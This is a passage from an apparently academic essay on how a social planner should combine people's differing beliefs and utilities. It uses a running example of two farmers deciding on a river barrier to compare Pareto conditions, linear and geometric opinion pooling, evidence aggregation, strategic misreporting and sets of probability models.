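The theorem does not specify the planner's weights, or even require them to be positive. As Gilboa and colleagues point out, it also allows a dictator, because a planner who copies Ana's beliefs and utilities satisfies both equations. The weight on a person's beliefs can also differ from the weight on their utilities, so the planner could rely on a hydrologist's forecast and ignore the hydrologist's wishes.

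The planner can rule out negative weights on beliefs by accepting a further condition, *dichotomous Pareto*, from *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante 2024). The condition concerns policies that can lead to only two outcomes, which everyone ranks in the same order. It requires the planner to follow any unanimous preference between two such policies. She meets it exactly when her belief is a weighted average of people's beliefs with no negative weights.

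The barrier is a policy of this kind, since both farmers prefer its result in a wet decade to its result in a dry one. Even Ben gives a wet decade a 20 percent chance, so both farmers would also choose the barrier over a lottery with a 19 percent chance of the better result and an 81 percent chance of the worse one. The planner must therefore give a wet decade a probability of at least 19 percent. Similar comparisons limit her probability to the range from 20 to 80 percent.

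The theorem can leave the planner's tastes as unrestricted as her beliefs. Brandl notes that if there are at least as many people as outcomes, their utility functions will usually be varied enough that any utility function is a weighted sum of them. With five farmers of unrelated tastes and the five river outcomes, the planner could want anything and still satisfy the theorem. It constrains her only if she has an independent reason for choosing particular weights.

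If the planner gives equal weight to people's beliefs about the river, she assigns a wet decade a probability of 0.5. The barrier then scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2, doing nothing scores 0 and the channel scores −2, so she builds the barrier. If she can't afford the barrier, she does nothing, whereas a planner who used the ex ante sum would dig the channel. Both rules give the barrier the same score because adding expected utilities has the same effect as averaging probabilities when people have the same tastes.

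The planner's ranking does not depend much on the exact weights. At a probability of 0.5, each farmer would gain 1 from the barrier and lose 1 from the channel, so any positive weights on their utilities give the same order. With equal weights on the utilities, the barrier is worth building if the probability of a wet decade is above 0.25, and a weight just over one-twelfth on Ana's belief is enough for that. The channel is not worth building at any weight on her belief.

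### Other arguments for the same rule

The planner could also start from shared tastes instead of shared probabilities. Danan and colleagues study a *common-taste Pareto principle*, which applies only when everyone ranks all the possible results of the two policies the same way. It covers the choice between the barrier and doing nothing, but not the channel. It also covers a choice between two fixed lotteries if everyone prefers the same one, which is all Harsanyi's argument requires. The planner therefore has to add up utilities, and any model she uses must be an average of models people hold.

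Qu (2017), in *Separate aggregation of beliefs and values under ambiguity*, reaches a similar conclusion for people who consider several models plausible and judge each policy by the worst of them. The planner again adds up utilities, and her set of models is a weighted average of people's sets. The common-taste principle limits the planner's set to averages of people's models. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) introduces a counterpart that requires her set to include certain averages. If we pick one model from each person's set, the planner's set must include some weighted average of the models we picked. When everyone, including the planner, has a single model, all these results reduce to averaging beliefs and adding utilities.

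Conditions on shared tastes may be easier to apply than the 2004 condition. The planner can see that both farmers like dry fields and dislike wasted money, but she would have to know their beliefs in detail to find out that they agree about an event like the silt prize.

In *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Billot and Qu (2021) propose a *belief-proof Pareto* condition, which limits unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. They show that this condition is equivalent to averaging beliefs and utilities separately. Their approach leaves more to judgement because somebody has to decide which beliefs are reasonable, and people whose beliefs differ may well disagree about that too.

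None of these conditions determines how much weight the planner should give each person. Brandl finds the weights by asking how the planner's ranking should change when people change their minds. The main axiom, *restricted monotonicity*, lets a person with new preferences break the planner's ties. Suppose Ana has no preferences at first, and the planner is indifferent between two policies. If Ana then comes to prefer one of them, and her new belief gives each possible result the same probability as the planner's belief did, the planner must now prefer that policy too.

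Brandl adds three milder axioms. The first requires the planner to be indifferent between all policies if everyone else is. The second requires that small changes in people's preferences cause only small changes in hers. The third prevents anyone from imposing a belief on her that she would not have reached without that person. In all but a few special cases, these four axioms lead to weighted averages of beliefs and utilities, in which each person's weights are positive and depend only on that person's preferences.

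The axioms imply that belief weights are positive. If some preferences gave Ana a positive weight and others a negative one, gradually changing the preferences from the first kind to the second would make her weight zero at some point. In a group of two, Ben's belief alone would then determine the planner's, which the axioms forbid. If Ana's weight were always negative, the planner would sometimes have to give an event a negative probability, which is impossible.

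Two more axioms fix the weights. The first, like Börgers and Choo's invariance axiom, requires the planner to ignore people's changes of mind about redundant policies, which makes each person's weights constant. The second requires her to treat people symmetrically, which makes the weights equal. She then takes a simple average of people's beliefs and adds up their utilities on the 0–1 scale.

The proof requires at least three people and four outcomes, and Brandl leaves open whether the theorem holds for two people. A planner using the same method would choose the barrier on the river, because both farmers' utilities run from −4 to 3.

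Treating people symmetrically is easier to defend for tastes than for forecasts. Ana's crops matter no more than Ben's, but if Ana has studied the river for thirty years, the planner has a good reason to give her forecast more weight. Without the symmetry axiom, Brandl's theorem allows this, with one fixed weight for each person's beliefs and another for their utilities.

All these arguments require the planner to separate people's beliefs from their tastes. Brandl acknowledges that the axioms make sense only if beliefs and utilities are people's real reasons for their preferences, not just numbers that fit their choices. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in an earlier draft of their paper, give this as one reason the economists Darrell Duffie and Yves Sprumont reject separate averaging. If a flood would change what money is worth to Ana, her choices do not reveal how likely she thinks a flood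 is, and it is unclear which utility function the planner should use for her.

Sprumont keeps the full Pareto principle and adds up each person's own expected utility on a 0–1 scale. In the river example, this amounts to the ex ante sum, which ranks the channel above doing nothing. That ranking seems a serious drawback to accept just to avoid the measurement problem, at least if the planner can question people directly or find a good proxy for their beliefs.

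### When people agree because each is missing something

As Mongin's urn example showed, a planner can go wrong by relying on a probability that people agree on when they have private information. *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2019) gives a similar example. Someone draws a card from a shuffled deck with one joker, and Alice and Bob will share the winnings from a single bet on whether the card is the joker. Alice learns privately that the card is not black, and Bob learns privately that it is not red. Each gives the joker a probability of about 4 percent and prefers to bet against it. But their combined information shows that the card is the joker, because it is neither black nor red.

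Mongin and Pivato call this *complementary ignorance*, because each person lacks what the other knows. The example counts against every condition above that relies on people's current beliefs. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of the joker, so the 2004 condition tells the planner to bet against it. They also have the same tastes, so the common-taste and dichotomous conditions give the same bad advice. The average of their beliefs is 4 percent too. (A geometric average would give the joker a probability of 1, because Alice has ruled out black and Bob has ruled out red.)

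The planner would get the right answer here if she averaged the beliefs people held before they learned anything and then took account of what they learned. But she doesn't need to average anything, because once she knows that one person has ruled out black and the other red, she can work out that the card is the joker. Mongin and Pivato add that hardly any real belief is free of earlier evidence. They prefer to distinguish between beliefs from which the planner can recover people's information and beliefs from which she cannot.

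Brandl gives a similar example of a horse race and concedes that the restricted conditions may be too strong when people have private information. But people who can talk and have a common interest would share what they know, which would remove the problem. People can also disagree for other reasons; the two duellists, for example, may be overconfident.

I think this problem is more common than the joker example suggests. Suppose Ana and Ben both start out thinking a wet decade is as likely as a dry one. Each then finds a different piece of evidence that is four times as likely before a wet decade as before a dry one. Each now gives a wet decade a probability of 0.8, and so does a planner who averages their beliefs. But if the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they make a wet decade 16 times as likely as a dry one, so the probability should be about 0.94. Neither farmer has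 ruled anything out, so the planner can't tell from their probabilities alone that the average is too low, and has to ask how they arrived at them.

### Separating the ethics from the evidence

Pivato and Tchouante think that the 2004 theorem covers too much at once, because how to weigh people's interests is an ethical question, while what to believe about the weather is a question about evidence. The best way to combine forecasts may depend on their sources, but that has no bearing on whether the planner should add up utilities.

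The silt prize shows how the theorem's conclusion about utilities can hold without its conclusion about beliefs. Both farmers put the chance of winning at 62 percent, but 48 of Ana's 62 points come from a wet decade with silt, and 56 of Ben's come from a dry one. Their disagreements about the weather and the silt happen to cancel out, much as their beliefs and tastes do in the case of the channel. It is hard to see why that coincidence should constrain the planner. Yet without agreements of this kind, the theorem would not restrict her belief at all. She can derive the sum of utilities using only agreements about things like the spinner.

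The planner can drop the coincidences simply by applying the Pareto principle only to events whose probability she also accepts. If she puts the chance of winning the silt prize at 59 percent, the farmers' agreement on 62 percent no longer restricts her. Pivato and Tchouante prove that under this version she must still add up utilities, with no negative weights, but is free to choose her belief.

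But a planner and two other people could agree for the wrong reasons. In one example, they start by giving an event probabilities of 1/6, 1/8 and 1/10. Each then receives different private evidence, and all three arrive at 1/4. Combining the evidence of any two of them would show that the event is certain. The planner therefore needs a source of agreement that does not depend on each person's private evidence.

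Mongin and Pivato separate two sources of uncertainty from the start, which on the river could be the weather and the spinner. Once the weather is known, the planner must respect unanimous preferences about bets on the spinner, but she does not have to respect unanimous preferences about bets on the weather. Under some standard consistency assumptions, everyone then gives the spinner the same probabilities, and the planner adds up utilities with positive weights. She can hold any belief about the weather. If she also had to respect unanimous preferences about bets on the weather, everyone would have to share her belief about it.

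Mongin and Pivato also describe the opposite compromise, which keeps the Pareto principle in full. The planner then has a belief about the spinner but none about the weather. As with the ex ante sum, she gives Ana's interests four times as much weight as Ben's after a wet decade. Mongin and Pivato mention the argument that Ana deserves a reward because she predicted the rain and probably prepared for it, and the counterargument that Ben may need more help because he did not prepare. They also mention the view that luck in forecasting should not decide questions of social ethics at all, which seems the most convincing to me.

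Pivato (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, uses the passage of time instead of a spinner. People learn from a stream of evidence, and the planner has to respect only unanimous preferences that remain stable in the long run. Suppose each year on the river is wet with some fixed but unknown probability, and the farmers eventually learn what it is. Ana will still want a channel only if that probability is above 2/3, and Ben only if it is below 1/3. Their agreement cannot last, so it does not bind the planner. Pivato proves that this principle also requires her to add up utilities. It barely restricts her belief, although she and the other people must consider some of the same things possible.

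In their 2024 paper, Pivato and Tchouante need neither the spinner nor the long wait. They use an idea from the mathematician Henri Poincaré's explanation of roulette. Suppose scientists measure the decade's rainfall as a fraction of the greatest amount possible, and write it as a decimal. Ana thinks high values are more likely, and her probability density at the value *x* is 2*x*. Ben thinks low values are more likely, and his density is 2(1 − *x*). The table shows the probability each assigns to a given digit being 4 or less.

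| Decimal digit | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| Third | 0.4975 | 0.5025 |
| Fourth | 0.49975 | 0.50025 |

The two farmers strongly disagree about the first digit but hardly at all about the fourth, because later digits depend on tiny differences in rainfall and neither farmer has a reason to think one tiny range is much more likely than the next. The same digits can produce other probabilities. A policy could have one result if the digit is 0, another if it is 1 or 2, a third if it is 3, 4 or 5, and a fourth otherwise. For later and later digits, the probabilities of these results approach 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent for anyone whose belief has a continuous density.

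Pivato and Tchouante consider policies that depend on later and later digits. They require that if everyone ends up preferring one sequence of policies to another, the planner does not end up with the opposite preference. They prove that she meets this condition exactly when her utility function is a weighted sum of everyone's, with no negative weights. The proof assumes that everyone agrees on how to rank at least two lotteries. It also covers people who keep several models in mind instead of one.

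The condition cannot restrict the planner's belief, because her belief makes no difference in the limit. If the probabilities approach q_1, q_2 and so on, the expected utility of the policy approaches

Σ_k q_k u(x_k),

whatever she thinks about rainfall. Learning that the decade will be wet would not change this limit. Private information therefore cannot create a misleading agreement about these policies, as it did with the joker. Nobody could measure rainfall precisely enough to carry out many of them, but the argument only asks how the planner ought to rank them.

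With equal weights, she can reject the channel from these results alone, because it lowers the total in either kind of weather. To decide on the barrier, she still needs a probability of a wet decade.

If that probability is completely free, the planner can ignore a belief that everyone shares. Suppose both farmers gave a wet decade a probability of 0.8. Both would then want the barrier, for the same reasons. Mongin and Pivato's theorem would still allow the planner to use 0.1, score the barrier at −1.2 and refuse to build it. She might be right to refuse if she had better evidence, but the theorem does not require it.

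The planner can prevent this by also accepting the dichotomous condition, which makes her belief an average of other people's. Pivato and Tchouante treat it as a separate principle, so she can accept or reject it without changing how she weighs people's interests. The joker example is a good reason to reject it while people still have evidence to share. Once Ana and Ben have told each other everything they know, and the planner knows nothing more, she has little reason to hold a belief outside the range from 0.2 to 0.8. The barrier is worth building over most of that range, but not below 0.25.

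## Combining several beliefs into one probability

To decide on the barrier, the planner needs one probability of a wet decade, but Ana says 0.8 and Ben says 0.2. Before she picks a formula for combining these numbers, she should find out why they differ. The farmers may have different evidence, for instance if each keeps a private rainfall record. They may have studied the same records and drawn different conclusions. Or they may have started with different priors, before either had any evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, conclude that no single method of combining probabilities works for every occasion. Which method suits the planner depends largely on why the farmers disagree.

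### What a lasting disagreement reveals

The easiest test is to let the farmers compare forecasts. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same prior must give an event the same probability once their probabilities for it are common knowledge, even if they haven't shown each other their evidence.

To see why, suppose the farmers share a prior, and it is common knowledge that Ana says 0.8 and Ben says 0.2. The situations that this common knowledge leaves open can be grouped by the private evidence Ana would have in each. Her probability of a wet decade must be 0.8 in every group, or her figure would not be common knowledge, so the shared prior must give a wet decade a probability of 0.8 across all these situations. Grouping the same situations by Ben's evidence shows that the shared prior must also give 0.2 across all of them, which is a contradiction.

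Two people with the same prior can go on disagreeing even when each knows the other's probability. In one of Aumann's examples, one person says 1/2 and the other says 1/3, and both know this. Their disagreement can persist because one of them is unsure whether the other knows both figures.

Aumann also shows how two people can resolve a disagreement by talking. Suppose both think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how often the other has tossed the coin, they can't tell how much evidence each figure is based on, since someone who saw three heads and one tail would also say 2/3. They may then need several rounds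 of announcing new figures, but the theorem implies that they will eventually agree.

So if Ana and Ben talk honestly for a long time and still say 0.8 and 0.2, private evidence cannot fully explain their disagreement. Either they had different priors, or at least one of them reasons badly or suspects the other of doing so. Harsanyi thought that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann says his theorem might be evidence against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions often do disagree. But he does not find this conclusive, since people also make systematic mistakes, such as disregarding unpleasant news.

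Aumann adds that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense as an indirect way of exchanging information, but not if the differences lie in their priors. A planner has to choose a policy in either case, but if the farmers differ only in their priors, she should treat the combined probability as a fair compromise, not as a better estimate of the chance of rain. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, similarly distinguish procedural reasons for a method, such as fairness, from epistemic ones, such as accuracy.

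### Arithmetic and geometric averages

The *linear pool* is the weighted arithmetic average of beliefs from the previous section. The *geometric pool* is a weighted geometric average,

p_0(s) = c · Π_i p_i(s)^{v_i},

where the constant *c* makes the probabilities of all the states add up to one. In both pools, the weights v_i are non-negative and add up to one.

With equal weights, the geometric average of 0.8 and 0.2 is √0.16 = 0.4 for both a wet and a dry decade, and rescaling the two figures to sum to 1 gives 0.5 each. Odds are easier to use when there are only two states. Ana thinks the odds of a wet decade are 4 to 1, and Ben thinks they are 1 to 4. The geometric average of 4 and 1/4 is 1, which means even odds. The linear pool also gives 0.5, so the choice of formula makes no difference in this example.

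It matters once the planner distinguishes more states, as in the earlier example where only Ana was certain that a wet decade would leave silt on Ben's land.

| State | Ana | Ben | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet with silt | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Wet without silt | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Dry | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.59 |

In the linear pool, a wet decade still has a probability of 0.5. In the geometric pool it has fallen to 0.41, although neither farmer has changed their mind about the weather. The geometric pool also gives zero probability to any state that at least one person gives zero. Ana gives zero to a wet decade without silt, so the pool does too, even though Ben gives it 0.1. Dietrich and List therefore apply the formula only to people who give every state a positive probability.

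The linear pool is stable because the combined probability of an event depends only on people's probabilities for that event, so no one can change the planner's probability of rain by adding distinctions to the agenda. Dietrich and List report a theorem that when there are at least three states, linear pools are the only methods that have this property and also keep any belief that everyone shares. This is because the combined probabilities of "wet with silt" and "wet without silt" must sum to the combined probability of "wet", whatever the individual probabilities are, and only a weighted average guarantees this.

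But the linear pool can make two events dependent even when everyone believes they are independent. Suppose Ana also gives a rise in the price of steel a probability of 0.8, Ben gives it 0.2, and both think it is independent of the weather. The probability of both a wet decade and a rise in the price of steel is then 0.64 for Ana and 0.04 for Ben, which averages 0.34. But the linear pool gives each event a probability of 0.5, so if they were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25. The geometric pool gives 0.25 here. Dietrich and List point out that it fails to preserve independence in other cases, and they doubt that a planner needs to preserve independence that is accidental.

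### The updating test

The linear pool has a more serious problem when people receive new information. Suppose the weather service issues a forecast that is right with probability 0.8 in either state. A forecast of "wet" multiplies everyone's odds of a wet decade by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a forecast of "dry" divides them by 4. The planner could let the farmers update and then combine their new beliefs, or combine their old beliefs and then update the result.

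| Probability of a wet decade | After a forecast of "wet" | After a forecast of "dry" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.941 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.059 |
| Linear pool of their new beliefs | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| Old linear pool, updated | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Geometric pool, in either order | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With the linear pool, whether the planner builds the barrier can depend on the order of updating and averaging. The barrier is worth building only if the probability is above 0.25. After a forecast of "dry", she builds it if the farmers update first (0.279) but not if she averages first (0.2). Anyone who knew the forecast in advance and wanted the barrier could get it built by publishing the forecast before the planner collected the farmers' probabilities. Dietrich and List call the requirement that the order not matter *external Bayesianity*.

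Geometric pools pass this test because news multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If Ana's and Ben's odds both rise fourfold, the geometric average of their odds also rises fourfold, but the odds implied by the arithmetic average of their probabilities generally don't.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, builds this requirement into a theorem about the whole planning problem. He assumes that the planner and everyone else maximise expected utility, and that at least one state has a positive probability for everybody. He then imposes three conditions:

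- When everyone learns that some event has occurred, the planner's new preferences are her old ones updated on that event.
- If everyone has the same belief about everything and is indifferent between two policies, the planner is indifferent too.
- Small changes in people's preferences cause only small changes in hers.

If people's utilities stay fixed, the planner meets these conditions exactly when she adds up utilities with fixed weights and combines beliefs in a geometric pool with fixed weights. If utilities vary and are diverse enough, the weights can depend on people's utilities but not on their beliefs.

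The theorem does not hold with exactly two states. If the only states are wet and dry, learning an event means learning either the weather or nothing, so the updating condition rules out very little, and a linear pool can satisfy it. The theorem applies to the river example if the planner makes the forecast part of the state. There are then four states, such as "wet, with a forecast of dry", and the forecast is an event that everyone can observe.

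Dietrich's result competes with the 2004 theorem, which led to linear pooling. Both farmers gave the silt prize a 62 percent chance. The 2004 condition required the planner to accept that figure, but the geometric pool in the silt table gives about 66 percent. Dietrich conjectures that only a planner who adopts one person's beliefs can satisfy both sets of conditions. Since the farmers reached 62 percent for conflicting reasons, overriding their agreement seems less bad than letting decisions depend on when the news arrives.

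He accepts that stability under finer descriptions is an advantage of linear pools, but thinks it is worth less than it appears. People who become aware of a new possibility often revise their old probabilities, and the linear pool then changes too.

### Pooling the evidence instead of the opinions

The updating test concerns evidence that everyone receives. When people have private evidence, the geometric pool adjusts too little. Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a 0.5 probability of a wet decade. Ana alone then finds evidence that is four times as likely before a wet decade as before a dry one, so she moves to 0.8. Ben has learned nothing, so the planner should also use 0.8, but the geometric pool gives 0.67 and the linear pool gives 0.65.

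The planner should instead start from the shared prior and count each person's evidence once. A person's evidence is the factor by which it changed that person's odds. If the pieces of evidence are independent of one another in each state, she multiplies the factors:

combined odds = prior odds × (Ana's odds / prior odds) × (Ben's odds / prior odds).

The answer depends heavily on the prior. The table applies the formula to Ana's 0.8 and Ben's 0.2.

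| Shared prior for a wet decade | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 |

If only one decade in ten is wet, then even Ben, at 0.2, must have found evidence of rain. The farmers' combined evidence justifies a probability of 0.9, which is higher than either farmer's own estimate. If nine decades in ten are wet, both have found evidence of drought, and the right answer is 0.1. Any formula that uses only 0.8 and 0.2 gives the same answer in both cases, so the planner has to ask what probability the farmers gave to rain before they saw their evidence.

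Dietrich and List call this kind of method *multiplicative pooling*. They prove that only this kind gives the same result whether one person learns something before the planner combines the beliefs or the whole group learns it afterwards. It does not preserve unanimity, and it should not when people have private evidence, as in the earlier case where two beliefs of 0.8 together justified 0.94.

Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, give a medical example. One newborn in a hundred has a genetic trait. Of those who test positive on test A, 70 percent have it, and of those who test positive on test B, 20 percent do. The tests are independent, both among babies with the trait and among babies without it. For a baby who is positive on both, the odds are

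(1/99) × 231 × 24.75 = 57.75,

which is a probability of 98.3 percent. Test B looks like evidence against the trait if one compares 20 percent with 70, but it raises the odds almost 25-fold.

Few people see this. Piccione and Rubinstein put a version of the question to 93 students in New York and East Anglia, with "a very small proportion" in place of 1 percent. A prior of 5 percent or lower would justify an answer of at least 91 percent, but only 3 percent of the students gave one that high. A fifth averaged the two figures and said 45 percent. Another 14 percent chose the higher figure, and 14 percent multiplied the two, which gives an answer lower than either. The students earned nothing extra for a correct answer, but these mistakes are so common that a planner should not expect a committee to pool its evidence correctly just because its members have heard each other's probabilities.

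Piccione and Rubinstein also model a society where people form opinions by averaging. Each newcomer receives a private signal, hears one existing member's opinion and takes the midpoint. If the signals are wrong 20 percent of the time, then once the spread of opinions settles, everyone's probability stays between 0.2 and 0.8, however much evidence the society has received. If people used Bayes' rule instead, a society in which everyone knew the truth would be stable.

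Multiplication, by contrast, can count the same evidence twice. If Ana and Ben both moved from 0.5 to 0.8 because they heard the same radio forecast, multiplying would give 0.94, when the right answer is 0.8. People usually share some of their evidence but not all of it. One remedy is to raise the geometric average of their odds to a power. A power of 1 gives the geometric pool, and with a prior of 0.5, a power equal to the number of people gives the multiplicative pool. For two farmers who both say 0.8, a power of 1.5 gives odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 0.89.

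The statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues tested this method in 2014 on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. They estimated that the power that gave the smallest squared error was between about 1.2 and 3.9. Moving the average forecast away from even odds therefore made it more accurate, but the best adjustment was far smaller than it would have been if everyone's evidence had been independent.

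### How much weight each person should get

Equal weights are the natural choice if the planner wants a fair compromise, but if she wants accuracy, she should give more weight to better forecasters, provided she can identify them.

Giving the better forecaster more weight helps only if the planner can reliably tell who that is. Suppose Ana's forecasts have an expected squared error of 1 and Ben's have 2, on a suitable scale, and that their errors are independent and average out to zero. A simple average of the two forecasts has an expected squared error of 0.75. The best weights, two-thirds for Ana and one-third for Ben, reduce it only to 0.67. If the planner mistakes Ben for the better forecaster and reverses these weights, it rises to 1. The unequal weights therefore beat the simple average in expectation only if she has more than a three-in-four chance of identifying the better forecaster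 correctly. Equal weights are a sensible default until somebody has a long track record.

Weighting by expertise raises a different problem, because people know about different things. Suppose the planner trusts Ana completely about wet decades with silt and Ben completely about dry ones. She would then take a probability of 0.8 from each of them, and the total would be 1.6. Dietrich and List note that a linear pool generally needs the same weights for every event to avoid this. The planner can instead ask each expert a separate question. If she takes the probability of a wet decade from Ana (0.8) and the probability of silt given a wet decade from Ben (0.5), she gets 0.4 for wet with silt, 0.4 for wet without silt and 0.2 for dry, which add up to one.

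The planner may also want the weights to stay consistent as people join or leave the panel. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, require that when two separate groups merge, the combined forecast lies between the two groups' forecasts. If the individual forecasts are varied enough, which takes at least three states, only one kind of rule meets this condition. The planner ranks the experts in tiers, uses only the highest tier present, and gives each expert in it a fixed weight. Ana's weight relative to Ben's then cannot depend on who else is on the panel. The condition is reasonable for people who share their evidence, but wrong for two groups with independent evidence, whose combined forecast may belong outside the range of both.

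In the river example, the planner doesn't need precise weights. A geometric pool justifies the barrier if Ana's belief has a weight above about 0.10, only slightly more than a linear pool requires.

### When people misreport their beliefs

Ben does not want the barrier, and he may realise that the planner will build it if he honestly reports 0.2. If he reports 0 instead, the geometric pool falls to 0 and the planner drops the barrier. The linear pool falls only to 0.4, so she still builds it. With the geometric pool, any report below about 0.027 is enough to stop her from building it.

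The planner could refuse to accept reports below 0.05 or above 0.95. Ben could then lower the geometric pool only to 0.31, and the planner would still choose the barrier. The linear pool already has such a limit, because nobody can move it by more than their own weight. But people can still manipulate it in closer cases. If Ana's probability were 0.45, Ben could lower the average from 0.325 to 0.225 by reporting 0 instead of his honest probability.

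Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, work out what happens when everyone exaggerates. In their simplest case, two people have the same tastes and know each other's beliefs, but the planner does not know their beliefs. She divides a fixed budget between two states, for example between flood defences for a wet decade and irrigation for a dry one. Everyone's utility is the logarithm of the amount set aside for the state that occurs, so the best share for a wet decade equals its probability. The planner uses the simple average of the two reported probabilities.

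Ana wants a share of 0.8 for flood defences, so she reports whatever probability brings the average closest to 0.8. Ben does the same for 0.2. They end up reporting 1 and 0. The average is 0.5, as it would have been if both had been honest, but the planner sees two people who claim to be certain of opposite things.

Exaggeration does change the result if both farmers lean the same way. Suppose Ben's probability were 0.7. Ana would report 1 and Ben would report 0.4, so the average would be 0.7 instead of the 0.75 that honest reports would give. Their reports would differ by 0.6, although their beliefs differ by only 0.1. In general, the result for two people whose beliefs differ is the median of three numbers, their two beliefs and 0.5. A planner who sees polarised reports should therefore not assume that people's beliefs are as far apart as their reports.

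With three states, exaggeration can hurt everyone. In another example from the same paper, one person gives the states probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 1/2 and 1/2. If both people reported honestly, the average would be 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Instead, each shifts probability towards the state that only they consider possible, and the average becomes 1/3 for each state, which both like less than the honest average.

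Chambers and colleagues then ask which ways of combining beliefs a planner could achieve through any procedure when people act strategically. They show that the combined belief must not change when people's beliefs move part or all of the way towards it. The simple average does not meet this condition, because if Ana moved from 0.8 to the combined figure of 0.5, the average would fall to 0.35.

The median passes this test, and with two states it also gives nobody a reason to lie. Suppose a hydrologist joins the farmers and reports 0.6. The median of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.6, and it stays at 0.6 if Ben reports 0 or Ana reports 1. But the median ignores how far apart people's probabilities are, and it can't be higher than all of them, even when people have independent evidence that together justifies a higher probability. Whether any attractive rule removes the incentive to lie with three or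 more states is still an open question in this setting.

These results assume that people want the same things and disagree only about the facts, as the farmers do about the barrier. The prospects are worse when tastes differ too. Chambers and colleagues cite a theorem by Eric Bahel and Yves Sprumont for this case. If a rule respects unanimity and always makes honesty the best strategy, then in each state a single person must dictate the outcome. For policies like the channel, the planner would do better to get her probabilities from people with no stake in the decision and to pay them for accuracy.

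## Keeping several models and choosing a policy

The planner can keep a set of models instead of combining several forecasts into one number. She can look for policies that do well under all the models and adopt a rule for cases where the models give conflicting results. This approach suits people who are unsure of their own forecasts. Suppose Ana now says only that the probability of a wet decade is between 0.4 and 0.9, and Ben says it is between 0.1 and 0.5.

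A person with a belief set P finds policy *f* clearly at least as good as policy *g* if

E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every model *p* in P.

If *f* is better under some models in the set and *g* is better under others, the person has no clear preference. They may still lean towards one option, but the other is better under some models they find plausible. Danan and colleagues take this definition from the economist Truman Bewley. The table shows what each farmer expects to gain compared with doing nothing.

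| Policy | Ana (0.4 to 0.9) | Ben (0.1 to 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | −1.6 to 1.4 | −1 to 1.4 |
| Barrier | 0.6 to 2.6 | −0.6 to 1 |

Ana clearly prefers the barrier to doing nothing, because she gains from it even at 0.4, but Ben has no clear preference. Neither farmer has a clear preference about the channel, so they no longer agree on a policy that the planner has to reject.

### Using only the models that everyone accepts

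Suppose the planner must follow every clear preference that the farmers share. Danan and colleagues prove that if tastes are diverse, she meets this condition exactly when

u_0 = Σ_i θ_i u_i, apart from a constant, and P_0 ⊆ ∩ P_i,

where θ_i is person *i*'s weight, and the overlap ∩ P_i covers everyone whose weight is positive. She adds up utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and uses only models that everyone she counts finds plausible. On the river, that means probabilities from 0.4 to 0.5.

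The lottery "Ben's loss", in which Ben loses 2 and Ana loses nothing, shows why. Ben never puts the probability of a wet decade above 0.5. So to him, a policy that causes his loss in a wet decade is clearly at least as good as one that causes it with a flat 50 percent chance. Ana is indifferent, so the planner must agree with Ben. If his losses count at all, none of the planner's models can give a wet decade a probability above 0.5. The same comparison with Ana's loss and a flat 40 percent chance rules out probabilities below 0.4.

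In the climate example, the French range is 10 to 50 percent and the British range is 40 to 60 percent, so the European Commission may use only probabilities from 40 to 50 percent.

The barrier's total gain for the two farmers is 8p − 2, where *p* is the probability of a wet decade. The farmers' ranges for *p* overlap between 0.4 and 0.5, where the total gain is 1.2 to 2, so the planner builds the barrier. She is more confident than Ben, who could not decide, and her range is narrower than either farmer's. That makes sense if each farmer has sound evidence that the other lacks. For example, Ana's records might rule out anything below 0.4, and Ben's might rule out anything above 0.5. If the ranges are only rough guesses, the planner has no such reason to trust the overlap.

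A small change in the ranges can also have a large effect. If Ben lowered his upper limit from 0.5 to 0.39, the overlap would disappear, and the planner would have to ignore one of the farmers. This approach especially favors people who claim to know the exact probability, because the planner must either give them no weight or adopt their number. If Ana's range were 0.1 to 0.9 and Ben insisted on exactly 0.2, a planner who counted both would have to use 0.2 and reject the barrier. If people find some models more plausible than others, an overlap may not be enough, since Nakamura's theorem requires them to share a most plausible model.

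### Using averages of people's models

The planner can instead accept only the common-taste Pareto principle, which covers shared clear preferences where tastes agree. By Danan and colleagues' theorem, any model she uses must then lie in the *convex hull* of people's belief sets, which contains all their models and every weighted average of them:

P_0 ⊆ conv(∪ P_i).

In the river example, the hull runs from 0.1 to 0.9. In the climate example, it runs from 10 to 60 percent, and would still do so if the French range were only 10 to 30 percent and did not overlap with the British one.

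The simplest case has two results, one of which everyone prefers. If everyone clearly prefers *f* to *g*, they all think *f* is at least as likely as *g* to produce the better result. They would still think so if each added everyone else's models to their own. Disagreement about the facts therefore cannot hide a conflict of interest here the way it does with the channel. The theorem requires only one pair of outcomes that everyone ranks the same way, so it also covers people with identical tastes.

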